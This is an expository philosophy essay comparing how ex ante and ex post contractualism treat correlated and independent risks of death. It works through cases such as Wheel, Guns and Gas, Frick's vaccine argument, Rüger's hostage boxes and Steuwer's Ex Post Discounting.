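# Correlated and independent risks of death in ex ante and ex post contractualism

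## What is a correlated risk of death, and what is a complaint?

Two people face correlated risks of death when the death of one makes the death of the other more likely, or less likely. Passengers on the same aeroplane face correlated risks, because a crash that kills one of them will probably kill most of the others. By contrast, a person's chance of a heart attack has almost nothing to do with whether a stranger in a distant city has one, so the two risks are nearly independent. The same is true of most accidents and most illnesses, except infectious diseases. The risks from a large asteroid would be correlated, as would those from an AI catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear.

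Correlation does not change any one person's chance of dying. A one in a million chance of death is the same size whether the person who faces it would die alone or with others. Some moral philosophers nevertheless think that correlation matters to how a government should treat a single person, and not only to insurers and emergency planners, who have a more obvious need to know how many people could die at once. Much of the disagreement about this takes place within contractualism, a theory on which the rightness of an act depends on what each affected person could say against it.

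### Contractualism and complaints

"Contractualism" can mean any view that bases morality on agreement, but in its narrow sense it means the theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Scanlon holds that people should be able to justify their actions to each person affected. An act is wrong, on his account, if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it.

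A person cannot reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens her. She also has to consider what the alternatives would do to other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a reasonable person withdraws her objection once she sees that every alternative would burden someone else more heavily. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this comparison the Greater Burden Principle and counts it among the essential elements of the theory. The principles that survive are those whose alternatives all face a more serious objection from somebody.

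Philosophers in this debate often use "complaint" for an objection that one person can raise, on her own behalf, to an act or principle. Its strength depends on what she stands to lose. On the Complaint Model, an interpretation of Scanlon that Alex Voorhoeve examines, that strength depends on both how badly off she would be in absolute terms and how much worse off she would be than under the arrangement that suits her best. An early death usually leaves a person badly off in both respects.

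Because a person must object "on her own behalf", she may object to what a principle does to her but not, as Suikkanen explains, to the fact that it affects many people at the same time. She may not appeal to impersonal values either. Scanlon differs here from utilitarians, who add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the act with the best total. Critics of utilitarianism object that this treats a whole population as though it were one large person, whose pleasures can make up for her pains. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, presents Scanlon's theory as the most systematic attempt to respect the separateness of persons instead.

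Scanlon illustrated the point with a case that philosophers call Transmitter Room. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has a large audience and an hour left to run. Waiting will not make his injury worse. Scanlon concludes that they should free Jones now, however many people are watching. He compares Jones's complaint about an hour of agony with each viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football, and does not add the viewers' complaints together.

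Bertram (2006), in a blog post titled *Philosophers and the World Cup*, jokingly doubted that this verdict is common outside the Harvard philosophy department. An argument from shared conviction is weaker if fewer people share the conviction. Still, Steuwer finds the verdict clear, and rival theories of risk have to explain it or explain it away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six swimmers trapped by a rising tide, five on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard who can reach only one of the rocks in time. Every swimmer has the same complaint against drowning. If complaints can never be added together, the lifeguard might as well toss a coin, which strikes most people as the wrong answer. Several philosophers, including Steuwer, therefore accept limited aggregation, which allows complaints to add up only if each is serious enough relative to the complaint it competes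 with. On this view, the complaints of five people who would die can outweigh the complaint of one, but the complaints of football fans can't outweigh Jones's, however many fans there are.

Scanlon's view has changed too. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), a paper for a New York University colloquium, he says it was a mistake to bar aggregation altogether. His earlier test compared one person's reason with only the strongest single reason on the other side, and he now thinks this fails the contractualist demand to take everyone's reasons into account. He argues that equal reasons can counterbalance one another. If four people are on one rock and three are on the other, the reasons of three people in the larger group offset those of the three in the smaller group. The fourth person then has a sufficient reason to reject any principle that would let the lifeguard save the smaller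 group.

Scanlon would still rescue Jones. On the revised account, a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about relieving great pain, so the viewers' enjoyment does not count against the rescue, however many viewers there are. Relevance does not depend only on size, though. Scanlon observes that the number of viewers does matter when the television company decides when to shut down the transmitter for routine maintenance. The revised account also keeps one part of the old restriction, that a reason for rejecting a principle must be some single person's own reason.

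Small risks of death are hard to place in this scheme. A complaint about such a risk is in one way as slight as a complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football, since people run similar risks whenever they cross a road, but in another way it is among the gravest, because the possible harm is death.

### Prospects and outcomes

Transmitter Room is unusual because everybody knows who will suffer and how much. When nobody knows this, contractualists have to decide whether a person's complaint depends on the risk she runs or on the harm she ends up with.

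Ex ante contractualism holds that a person's complaint depends on her prospects at the time of choice. A harm that is less likely to happen to her adds less to her complaint.

Ex post contractualism holds that complaints depend on the outcomes people end up with. Whoever turns out to be the victim has a victim's complaint, even if nobody could have predicted who that would be.

Suikkanen calculates ex ante burdens in a way familiar from decision theory. A person's expected burden under a principle is p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …, where b₁, b₂ and so on are the sizes of the burdens it might impose on her, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. She can reasonably reject the principle if her expected burden is high and some alternative gives nobody an expected burden as high.

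The ex ante and ex post views can reach very different conclusions about driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man in a large city who benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving, until a careful, sober driver kills him while he is walking his dog. Ex ante, he had a very small chance of dying this way and was nearly certain to benefit, so it is hard to see how he could reasonably reject a principle that permits cars. Ex post, he has lost his life, and a ban on cars would not have deprived anyone else of anything comparable. The ex post view may therefore forbid driving, along with every other useful activity that is practically certain to kill somebody eventually.

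The ex ante view also faces an objection, which led Scanlon to reject it in 1998. A rule might pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research is productive enough, the rule improves everyone's prospects, so nobody seems to have an ex ante complaint against it, yet most people would still call it wrong. Scanlon defended the ex post view at that time but later gave it up. Suikkanen reports that he had endorsed the ex ante view by 2013; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more cautiously places him among the majority of contractualists who now favour either the ex ante view or some mixture of the two.

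### One risk, three patterns

Both examples concern one person at a time, but correlation involves at least two people. To describe it, we need to distinguish individual risks from the joint pattern of risks. An individual risk is one person's probability of death, without taking into account what happens to anyone else. The joint pattern is the probability of each combination of deaths and survivals.

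Suppose that Ann and Ben each have an even chance of dying tonight. If a single coin toss determines which of them dies, exactly one of them will die. If each has a separate coin toss, there is a one in four chance that both die and a one in four chance that neither does. If a single toss determines whether both die or both live, each of those outcomes has an even chance. In all three cases, each person's risk of death is one half and the average number of deaths is one.

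Steuwer works with the same three patterns on a much larger scale. He takes the first two cases, Wheel and Guns, from Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015) and adds a third, Gas. In each case, a comet is heading for the American Midwest with a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the government acts. The government has two ways to avert the disaster. Under the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The second spares Bob but exposes forty million Californians to a small risk of death. The cases differ only in how that risk works.

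In Wheel, a roulette wheel spins in the sky above California and releases a ball that kills exactly one person. In Guns, an automated weapons system shoots down the comet but also has a separate gun trained on each Californian. Each gun has a one in forty million chance of firing, independently of the others. In Gas, the government releases a gas that will drift to California. The gas has a one in forty million chance of reacting with another substance and turning toxic, which would kill everyone in the state. Otherwise nobody dies.

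Steuwer stipulates that the wheel, the guns and the gas all work indeterministically, so that no Californian is already bound to die when the government chooses. Otherwise, one person might already be certain to die without anyone knowing it, and everyone would face the same risk only relative to what the government knows.

| | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each Californian | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
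| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 100% | about 63% | 1 in 40 million |
| Chance that at least two people die | 0 | about 26% | 1 in 40 million |
| Chance that at least three people die | 0 | about 8% | 1 in 40 million |
| Relation between any two people's risks | negative correlation | independence | perfect correlation |

The expected number of deaths is the average of the possible tolls, weighted by their probabilities. It equals the number of people multiplied by the risk to each, whether or not the risks are correlated, so forty million people who each face a one in forty million risk give one expected death in every column. In Guns, the risks are independent, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The probability that no gun fires is (1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000, which is very close to 1/e, or 37 per cent, leaving a 63 per cent chance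 of at least one death. The chance of exactly one death is also about 37 per cent, so the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent, made up of about 18 per cent for exactly two and 8 per cent for three or more.

The cases differ in what one death implies about everyone else's fate. Suppose a Californian learns that the government's choice has killed her neighbour, but does not yet know her own fate. In Wheel, she knows she is safe, because the ball kills only once. In Guns, she learns nothing about her own gun. In Gas, she knows that she will die too.

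Wheel is therefore a case of negative correlation, though a lottery with one loser can look like a model of people who run separate risks. The correlation between any two Californians is only −1/39,999,999, but this is the lowest value that every pair among forty million people can share, and over so many pairs it is enough to remove all uncertainty about the death toll. The standard deviation of the toll, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, is zero in Wheel, about 1 in Guns and about 6,300 in Gas, so independence, as in Guns, lies between two extremes. Steuwer also describes Wheel and Gas as opposite extremes, because Wheel concentrates all the risk in the certainty of a single death, whereas Gas spreads it evenly over everybody.

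Gas and Guns are the closer pair for comparing a universal catastrophe with ordinary accidents. Moving from Gas to Wheel changes two things, because Wheel removes the shared fate and also fixes the number of victims, which independent risks would leave open. Guns is unrepresentative in one respect, however. It has a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, but only because the expected toll is so small. If independent risks gave an expected toll of a thousand, as they might for some common kind of accident in a large country, the chance of no deaths would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. It would then be practically certain that somebody dies, as it is in Wheel, although the exact number of deaths could still vary.

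Philosophers accept this arithmetic but disagree about its moral significance, even when they agree on the ex post view's starting point. Steuwer argues that an ex post contractualist should find Wheel and Guns equally hard to justify, while Jay Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025), denies that equal expected losses call for equal treatment. Gas raises a different problem for the ex post view, because there even the worst-off Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying. Every Californian runs the same risk under the wheel, the guns and the gas, which raises the question of whether the pattern of deaths can change what anyone may complain of.

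## Does correlation matter to ex ante contractualism?

For an ex ante contractualist, each person's complaint depends only on her own prospects, so correlation between people's risks does not change it. Correlation can still affect what an ex ante contractualist should do, but only indirectly, either because one person's death is evidence about the danger to others or because something besides complaints matters morally.

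The most developed version of ex ante contractualism is in Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Steuwer also lists Aaron James and Rahul Kumar as ex ante contractualists. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that the view captures many common intuitions about whom to protect from risk, however one interprets claims about probability. Rüger (2018) reconstructs Frick's version in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, then rejects it on contractualist grounds.

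### How other people drop out of the formula

Ex ante contractualists discount a possible harm by its improbability and set the result against whatever the person can expect to gain:

strength of complaint = p × L − B

Here p is the probability that the policy harms this person, L is the size of her loss if it does, and B is her expected benefit, with L and B measured relative to some alternative policy. If the result is zero or negative, her prospects are at least as good as under the alternative, and she has nothing to object to.

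If we assume that a person's loss from dying, L, is the same whoever else dies, then only her probability of dying, p, could reflect correlation. Steuwer imagines Charlotte Williams, who lives in Santa Barbara, California. To find her p, we add up the probabilities of all the policy's possible outcomes in which she dies.

Wheel has forty million possible outcomes, one for each possible victim. Charlotte dies in one of them, which has a probability of one in forty million. Gas has two possible outcomes, and she dies in the one where the gas turns toxic, which also has a probability of one in forty million. Guns has 2^40,000,000 possible outcomes, because each gun either fires or does not, and Charlotte dies in the half where her gun fires. Those outcomes differ only in which of the other guns fire, and the probabilities of all the possible results for the other guns add up to one. Her risk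 is therefore 1/40,000,000 × 1, which is again one in forty million.

How many other people die with her makes no difference to the sum.

The comparison with Bob Johnson, who would otherwise lose a leg, therefore has the same result in all three cases. Rüger uses a scale on which death is 0, a life in full health is 10 and, for illustration, life with one paralysed leg is 8. If losing a leg is about as bad as that, Bob is certain to lose 2, so his complaint is 2. Charlotte's complaint is 10 × 1/40,000,000, or 0.00000025, and she has no expected benefit to subtract, because the comet is heading for the Midwest, not for her. Bob's complaint is eight million times as strong as hers. Unless the Californians may add their complaints together, the government should spare his leg.

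For the probabilities in the formula, Frick uses epistemic probability, which reflects what the decision-maker knows, whereas Steuwer's objective ex ante contractualism uses objective chance. The two are equal in these cases because the wheel, the guns and the gas all work indeterministically.

### A risk worth taking for one child

Frick supports this way of measuring complaints mainly with the Argument from the Single Person Case. Rüger presents it through Frick's example of a virus that will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of no protection, and its outcomes for different children are independent.

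Suppose first that only one child is in danger. The riskier vaccine gives her an expected well-being of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, against 8 with the paralysing one. Anyone who cared only about her would choose the riskier vaccine, and would still choose it if life with a paralysed leg were worth anything less than 9.99.

The formula gives the same answer. Her risk of death is 0.001, and death would deprive her of the 8 units she could have had with a paralysed leg, so her expected loss is 0.008. Rüger points out that the loss is relative to that life and not to full health, which he thinks Frick overlooks. She also has a 0.999 chance of gaining 2 units, an expected gain of 1.998. Her net expected gain is 1.99, so she has no complaint.

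We can now add a second child with the same prospects and her own dose. The first child's prospects do not change, and the second child has no more to object to than the first had. We can repeat this step until there are one million children. Whatever then happens, we can give each child the same justification, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest." Nobody could honestly say this to the children after choosing the paralysing vaccine. The argument supports ex ante Pareto, the principle that we should choose an option that gives every person higher expected well-being. Ex post egalitarians have their own reasons for rejecting that principle. Rüger admits to finding the argument "very seductive" but thinks that contractualists should reject it too.

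Adding children makes it more likely that somebody will die. A single child is very unlikely to die, but among a million children the expected number of deaths is 1,000, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 10^434. An ex post contractualist therefore treats somebody's death as a certainty and prefers the paralysing vaccine. Frick replies that the ex post contractualist confuses "we know that someone will die" with "there is someone whom we know will die". On his view, a child has an undiscounted complaint at the time of choice only if we know that she in particular will die.

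Correlation removes part of this dispute. Suppose the riskier vaccine comes in a single batch, with a 99.9 per cent chance of protecting every child and a 0.1 per cent chance of protecting none. Each child's expected well-being is still 9.99, the expected number of deaths is still 1,000, and every step of Frick's argument still holds. In one respect the argument is easier to accept, because adding children no longer makes it virtually certain that somebody will die. The chance that anyone dies is one in a thousand whether the batch goes to one child or to a million.

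The number of children who will die if the batch fails does grow. A parent thinking only of her own child would have no reason to consider that number. Anyone who thinks that risking a million deaths at once needs further justification has to base that view on something other than the children's individual complaints.

### Policies with later stages

The Argument from the Single Person Case seems to permit too much. It would allow even Scanlon's compulsory medical experiments if they improved everyone's prospects. Frick blocks this result with his Decomposition Test. A policy passes only if each of its stages is justifiable to each person when the time comes to carry it out.

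The experiments have two stages. In the first, a lottery selects the subjects, and nobody has a strong objection, because the chance of selection is small and the expected medical benefit is large. In the second, researchers have to force the people selected to undergo something painful and dangerous. Those people can no longer discount the harm by the chance that it will fall on somebody else. Their complaints are far stronger than those of anyone who merely hopes to benefit from the research, so the policy fails.

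The riskier vaccine passes because, once the children have been injected, nobody has to do anything further to those it does not protect. Wheel also passes because the ball falls without anyone having to act further. Wheel would fail if the wheel only printed a name and an official then had to shoot that Californian.

Under perfect correlation, there is no stage at which some people have lost and others still stand to gain from their loss. Gas has only one stage, the release, and after that either everyone in California is safe or everyone is dying. But a policy can fail the test even when people share a fate. Suppose that doctors give the single batch to one child at a time, and that they would discover a failure soon enough to give the remaining children the paralysing vaccine instead. If the first child dies, the whole batch is useless, and carrying on with it means certain death for every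 remaining child. A policy of carrying on regardless is unjustifiable to each of them at that stage. It therefore fails the test, even though it singles none of them out and gave each the same expected well-being of 9.99 at the outset.

Under a policy of stopping at the first failure, the child who goes first has an expected well-being of 9.99. Each of the others has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of a paralysed leg, so their expected well-being is 9.998. If a lottery decides who goes first, every child has better prospects than if they all had the vaccine on the same day, so ex ante Pareto favours this policy.

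If the failures were independent, there would be no reason to wait, because one child's death would be no evidence about the next child's dose. Ex ante contractualists therefore have a reason to treat correlated risks differently, even though each person's initial complaint is the same. This reason applies only if we can observe a few cases before exposing everyone, so it disappears when the first failure kills the whole population, as in Gas.

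### When total harm counts separately

Frick does not think that complaints settle every question about risk. As Rüger reports, he discusses a mine in which one man is trapped. A costly rescue would save him, but the same money could make the mine safer for everyone else who will ever work there, cutting each person's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The trapped man faces certain death, and each of the others stands to lose only a reduction of two percentage points. On the ex ante view his complaint is the strongest, however many colleagues he has. (Whether identified victims deserve this priority is controversial in its own right.)

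With a hundred colleagues, the expected number of deaths from the rescue is two, and Frick would carry it out. With a thousand, the expected number is twenty. Frick thinks that at some number of expected deaths, which could be higher or lower than twenty, the view "goes too far" and we ought to leave the trapped man. He would then appeal to a principle outside contractualism, concerned with people's well-being in general, and count the "much greater loss of life" against the rescue.

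Frick lets total harm count as a separate consideration, so correlation could still matter, depending on how total harm is measured. If it is measured by the expected number of deaths, correlation makes no difference, because it does not affect that number.

A "much greater loss of life" could also mean a loss that will actually happen. If accidents in the mine are independent, rescuing the trapped man will very probably lead to between ten and thirty more deaths. Suppose instead that the only danger is a single collapse that would kill all thousand miners, and the safety work would cut its probability from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss is still twenty lives, but now there is a 98 per cent chance that the rescue leads to no additional deaths and a 2 per cent chance that it leads to a thousand. The case for leaving the man is then much weaker for somebody who gives weight only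 to nearly certain losses, but stronger for somebody with a special aversion to large disasters. Both would be responding to correlation, but on the basis of a principle about totals that no miner could invoke as his own complaint.

Rüger finds this supplement ad hoc. He notes that ex post contractualists could make the same move and say that, although their theory favours the paralysing vaccine, a million paralysed legs are too great an overall loss to ignore. If contractualists may appeal to another principle whenever their own has an unwelcome implication, testing the theory against cases becomes hard.

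John's assessment is milder. He discusses a conflict, made famous by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. A programme that removes a one in 100,000 risk of death from a million people prevents ten expected deaths. A programme that removes a one in two risk from ten people prevents five, but each of those ten has a far stronger ex ante complaint if the other programme goes ahead. John thinks the ex ante view handles many such conflicts well but may be impossible to reconcile with all our moral intuitions. He concludes that it identifies considerations any ethics of risk should include, even if it isn't a complete ethics of risk.

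### Does the ex ante view aggregate in secret?

Rüger's main objection is that ex ante contractualism allows a disguised form of the aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. He imagines a villain who has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes, Zeta behind ordinary glass and the other twenty-five behind extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta, who will die, or at the other twenty-five, whose glass will deflect the bullets but crack and leave them permanently disfigured, at a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Contractualists should save Zeta, because no one else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

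Next, the villain makes the boxes opaque, so nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage now has a one in 26 chance of being that person. If the villain shoots at the ordinary glass, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or 9.62. If he shoots at the heavy glass, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or 9.52. The first option is better for everyone ex ante, so Frick's view requires you to let the villain kill whoever is behind the ordinary glass. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should affect that person's claim.

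The number of hostages also affects the verdict. With twenty people behind heavy glass, the two options would be equally good for each hostage. With nineteen, you would have to save the person behind the ordinary glass, and with twenty-one you would have to let that person die. Yet the disfigurement is no worse for anyone when one more person suffers it. This looks to Rüger just like letting many small harms outweigh a death.

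An ex ante contractualist can reply that the numbers matter because they change each person's own prospects. The more boxes of heavy glass there are, the less likely any given hostage is to be behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage weighs her own possible death against her own possible disfigurement, as she might in a gamble that affected nobody else. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". Rüger concedes that the reply has some force, since his objection assumes that contractualists will find the verdict in the opaque case dubious. Frick in turn accuses ex post contractualists of aggregating across possible worlds, because they treat the victim's complaint as stronger when somebody or other was likely to die.

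The ex ante reply is correct about each hostage's prospects, but it leaves out a conflict between their interests. Steuwer illustrates this conflict with a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. She knows that one has disease x and the other disease y, but not which patient has which. Since their prospects are identical, she could treat the choice as a trade-off within each patient's life. But whatever she does will help one patient to the other's detriment, and Steuwer thinks she should not deceive herself about that.

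Steuwer's objective version of the ex ante view handles the opaque boxes better. The person behind the ordinary glass is already a particular person who would certainly die, so it does not discount her complaint. His version would lose this advantage if a roulette wheel picked the victim after you had chosen, because he accepts that the government may use the wheel over California.

All of these cases involve negative correlation. If one hostage dies, the other twenty-five are more likely to survive, and what helps Deborah harms Eric. If the doctor knew that both patients had the same disease, but not which one, her ignorance would not hide a conflict between their interests.

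The villain could also offer a shared risk. Suppose he will either disfigure all 26 hostages or run a lottery with a 1 in 26 chance of killing them all and a 25 in 26 chance of releasing them all unharmed. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.5 if he disfigures them and 9.62 if he runs the lottery, so the ex ante view favours the lottery. In this lottery, nobody dies to spare anybody else a disfigurement, and adding hostages changes neither the odds nor which option the view favours. Rüger's objection therefore does not apply to this case.

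Rüger's own theory agrees with the ex ante view here. *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (Rüger 2020) defends an ex post approach on which an option is permissible if and only if the expected strongest complaint against it is at most as strong as the expected strongest complaint against the alternative. The strongest complaint against the lottery is the loss of a life worth 9.5, discounted to one twenty-sixth, which is about 0.37. The strongest complaint against disfiguring everyone is a loss of 0.5 with a probability of 25/26, or about 0.48. Rüger's principle therefore permits the lottery and rules out the disfigurement.

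People's interests are less harmonious in Gas. The Californians would all live or die together, but Bob Johnson is outside California and keeps his leg because they run the risk. No Californian gains from another's death, so there is no hidden aggregation among them. If the ex ante verdict is wrong, the reason must be that it aggregates too little. Forty million people could die together, yet their complaints count for no more against Bob's than Charlotte's alone would.

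## Who can complain ex post if no one is certain to be harmed?

On the ex post view, a Californian who dies has a much stronger complaint than Bob Johnson has about his leg. But the government must choose before anyone dies, and under some of its options it is possible that nobody will. An ex post view can guide that choice only if it has a way to weigh a complaint that nobody has yet and perhaps nobody ever will have.

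Otsuka answers that we should discount a harm by the chance that someone will suffer it, not by each particular person's chance of suffering it. He develops the idea through a sequence of cases called Dust, Wheel and Guns.

### From Dust to Guns

In Dust, Bob again loses his leg if the government takes its first option. Its second option releases a cloud of dust over California. The dust will kill exactly one person, who has a genetic predisposition that makes it fatal. Nobody can find out in time who this is, so as far as the government knows, each of the forty million Californians has a one in forty million chance of being that person.

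If we discount each Californian's complaint by that chance, Bob's is by far the strongest. Yet Steuwer finds it intuitively clear that Bob should lose his leg. Adding up the Californians' complaints would give this answer. On the earlier scale, where death counts as 10 and losing a leg as 2, forty million complaints of 0.00000025 come to 10, the same as the complaint of one person facing certain death. But anyone who adds up such small complaints here will find it hard to avoid adding up the football fans' complaints against Jones.

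Otsuka avoids this, as Steuwer explains, by pointing to a difference between the two crowds. No football fan suffers the sum of all the fans' disappointments. In Dust, by contrast, one person of flesh and blood really will die, and only the government's ignorance prevents it from naming her. The government can still describe her as the Californian with the genetic predisposition. Under that description her chance of death is 100 per cent, so her complaint is 10 and outweighs Bob's. (Steuwer's objective ex ante view agrees about Dust, for the same reason as in the case of the opaque boxes.)

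No such description is available in Wheel, where the ball is not bound to hit any particular Californian. Otsuka still thinks that Bob should lose his leg, because somebody will die if the wheel spins, and death is a greater harm than losing a leg, whoever suffers it. He accepts that the victim's identity may be unknowable even in principle, because there may be no fact about whom the wheel would have killed if it had spun. He does not think this undermines the case for preventing the greater harm.

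Steuwer replies that Bob could ask whose complaint outweighs his. In Dust there is an answer, even if nobody knows it. In Wheel, if the government takes Bob's leg, the wheel never spins and there will never be anyone for whose sake he lost it. Steuwer also argues that the eventual victim would not have been allowed to save herself by letting Bob lose his leg. A Californian would have to call an ambulance to save Bob's leg, even at a tiny risk that the ambulance would slide out of control and kill her. If she could not put her own safety first, she can hardly complain that a government with no reason to favour her did not put it first either.

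Neither argument is likely to persuade Otsuka. The first depends on the premise that a complaint must belong to a particular person at the time of choice, which he denies. In the second, what the victim could have done for herself depends on the risk she faced beforehand, when she had no more reason than anyone else to expect the ball. It would be harder to tell her that she had to accept certain death for the sake of Bob's leg. Still, Bob's question shows that Otsuka has to give up the claim that the government would owe it to any one Californian to choose as it does.

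In Guns, it is uncertain how many people will die and who they will be. Otsuka thinks we should still prevent the greatest expected harm and not simply favour victims we can identify. The chance that at least one Californian dies is 63 per cent, so a complaint discounted by that chance is worth about 6.3, more than three times Bob's. But the guns may kill more than one person, and discounting by the chance that at least one dies does not settle how much any further deaths should count.

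### Must a death be certain?

In *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), Sophia Reibetanz admits the victim's full complaint only when someone is certain to be harmed.

Reibetanz supports the full complaint with a case that Suikkanen retells. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can operate the device that finds and removes mines, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so going out would give you pneumonia. The mine would do its victim ten times as much harm. If the pneumonia counts as 1, each labourer's ex ante complaint is 10 × 1/100, or 0.1, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong because we know that somebody will hit the mine, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount his complaint. On her view, his complaint is 10 and you should go out.

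She does not extend this reasoning to cases where it is possible that nobody will be harmed. In those cases, she thinks we are not entitled to anticipate a victim's complaint, and only each person's own prospects count. Her restricted view therefore rules out Wheel but permits Guns, even though the expected number of deaths is the same in both.

Steuwer, who credits Otsuka with a similar argument, objects that a trivial change to a case can remove the guarantee of harm. Suppose that a coin toss will benefit one of two people and harm the other, and that the gamble is in both people's interests beforehand. Since one of them is bound to lose, the restricted view may forbid the toss. But if the coin could also land on its edge, and neither person would be harmed in that case, harm is no longer guaranteed and the restricted view allows the toss. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility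 could make a wrong act permissible.

The same can happen in Reibetanz's own case. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the old mine is a dud, the labourers' strongest complaint drops from 10 to just under 0.1, and it becomes permissible to do nothing to protect them.

The condition also excludes more than freak accidents. If each person has some chance of surviving and the risks are independent, there is some chance that everyone survives. With Frick's riskier vaccine and a million children, that chance is minute but not zero. Taken literally, the restricted view therefore agrees with the ex ante view about every set of independent risks, including cases in which most ex post contractualists regard a death as certain. A defender of Reibetanz could treat a 99.9 per cent chance that someone will die as near enough to a guarantee. But then a change from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent would have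 as drastic an effect as the chance of the coin landing on its edge had before.

### A complaint for each rank

Steuwer is not an ex post contractualist, but he proposes a better rule for those who are, called Ex Post Discounting. It assigns complaints to people identified by their rank in how well off they are, such as "the worst-off Californian" and "the second worst-off Californian". Different people fit these descriptions in different outcomes. For example, the worst-off Californian is Charlotte if only her gun fires, but her neighbour if only the neighbour's gun fires.

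To apply the rule, we rank everyone in each possible outcome by how strong their complaint would be, breaking ties in some way, perhaps alphabetically. We then work out the probability that whoever holds a given rank dies, and discount the complaint at that rank accordingly. The worst-off Californian dies in every outcome with at least one death, the second worst-off in every outcome with at least two, and so on.

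| Person | Chance of death in Wheel | Chance of death in Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off Californian | 1 | 0.632 |
| Second worst-off | 0 | 0.264 |
| Third worst-off | 0 | 0.080 |
| Fourth worst-off | 0 | 0.019 |
| All lower ranks combined | 0 | 0.004 |
| Total before rounding | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to one because the expected number of deaths is one. An outcome in which three people die adds its probability to each of the first three ranks, so the column's total counts it three times. Since the total counts every outcome once per death, it equals the expected number of deaths.

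A slight chance that the roulette ball misses everyone now reduces the worst-off Californian's complaint only slightly. If the chance is one in a billion, the complaint falls from 10 to 9.99999999.

The rule also settles the choice between Guns and Bob's leg. The worst-off Californian has a complaint of about 6.3, and the second worst-off has a complaint of about 2.6. Both are stronger than Bob's complaint of 2, so Bob should lose his leg, as in Wheel.

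The two cases differ if Bob stands to lose more. Suppose the first option would injure him so badly that his loss is 7. The worst-off Californian's complaint still outweighs his in Wheel, where it is 10, but not in Guns, where it is 6.3. The Californians' complaints outweigh Bob's in Guns only if we may add the second worst-off person's 2.6, which brings their total to 8.9.

Some philosophers, such as Victor Tadros, would welcome the difference. Tadros compares an option that is certain to kill exactly one person with another that has a 75 per cent chance of killing someone, including a 25 per cent chance of killing two. In Ann and Ben's case, the single toss that decides which of them dies matches the first option, and the separate tosses match the second. Tadros would choose the separate tosses, because he thinks we have a special reason to prevent it from being certain that somebody will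 die. He argues that two deaths are not twice as hard to justify as one, since they happen to separate people and nobody suffers a double loss.

Steuwer thinks the separateness of persons supports the opposite conclusion. On Tadros's view, we have less reason to prevent a second death than a first. But the second person to die loses as much as she would have lost had she been the only one to die, and respect for her as an individual seems to require us to give her loss the same weight in either case. Steuwer concludes that an ex post contractualist should be indifferent between Tadros's two options, and between Wheel and Guns.

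Steuwer is right about the size of the second person's loss, but his conclusion also requires the ex post contractualist to add up complaints across ranks. Limited aggregation might allow this in Guns because nearly all the risk falls on the first few ranks. The complaints of the three worst-off Californians, at 6.3, 2.6 and 0.8, already come to 9.8, so it would hardly matter if the rest were too weak to count.

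### One state or many counties

Steuwer uses a case called Water to illustrate a less welcome feature of Ex Post Discounting. A pollutant in the groundwater will make every Californian lose the little finger of their right hand. A chemical can neutralise it, but gives each resident an independent one in forty million chance of death. Each county has its own water system and decides for itself whether to use the chemical.

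Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so the chance that the chemical kills at least one of them is only slightly over 1 per cent. For all of California, the chance is 63 per cent. Suppose that life without a little finger is worth 9.8 out of 10. Anyone the chemical kills loses 9.8, but if nobody uses it, everyone loses a finger, and so 0.2. The worst-off person's complaint against the chemical is 9.8 multiplied by the chance that someone dies. In the county this is about 0.11, less than the complaint against losing a finger, so the county may release the chemical. In the state it is about 6.2, so the government may not release it.

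About 89 districts of this size would cover California. Some counties are much larger, so Steuwer imagines dividing the decision there among several local authorities. If every district goes ahead, each Californian drinks the same water, runs the same risk and keeps the same finger as if the state had decided. On the ex post view, each district's decision is justifiable to all its residents, but the same policy is unjustifiable to someone if the state government adopts it.

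None of the local governments wrongs anybody, yet the state government would wrong some resident by doing exactly what they did. Steuwer asks who that resident could be. Ex post contractualism seems to imply that combining groups of people who have no complaint gives one of them a complaint.

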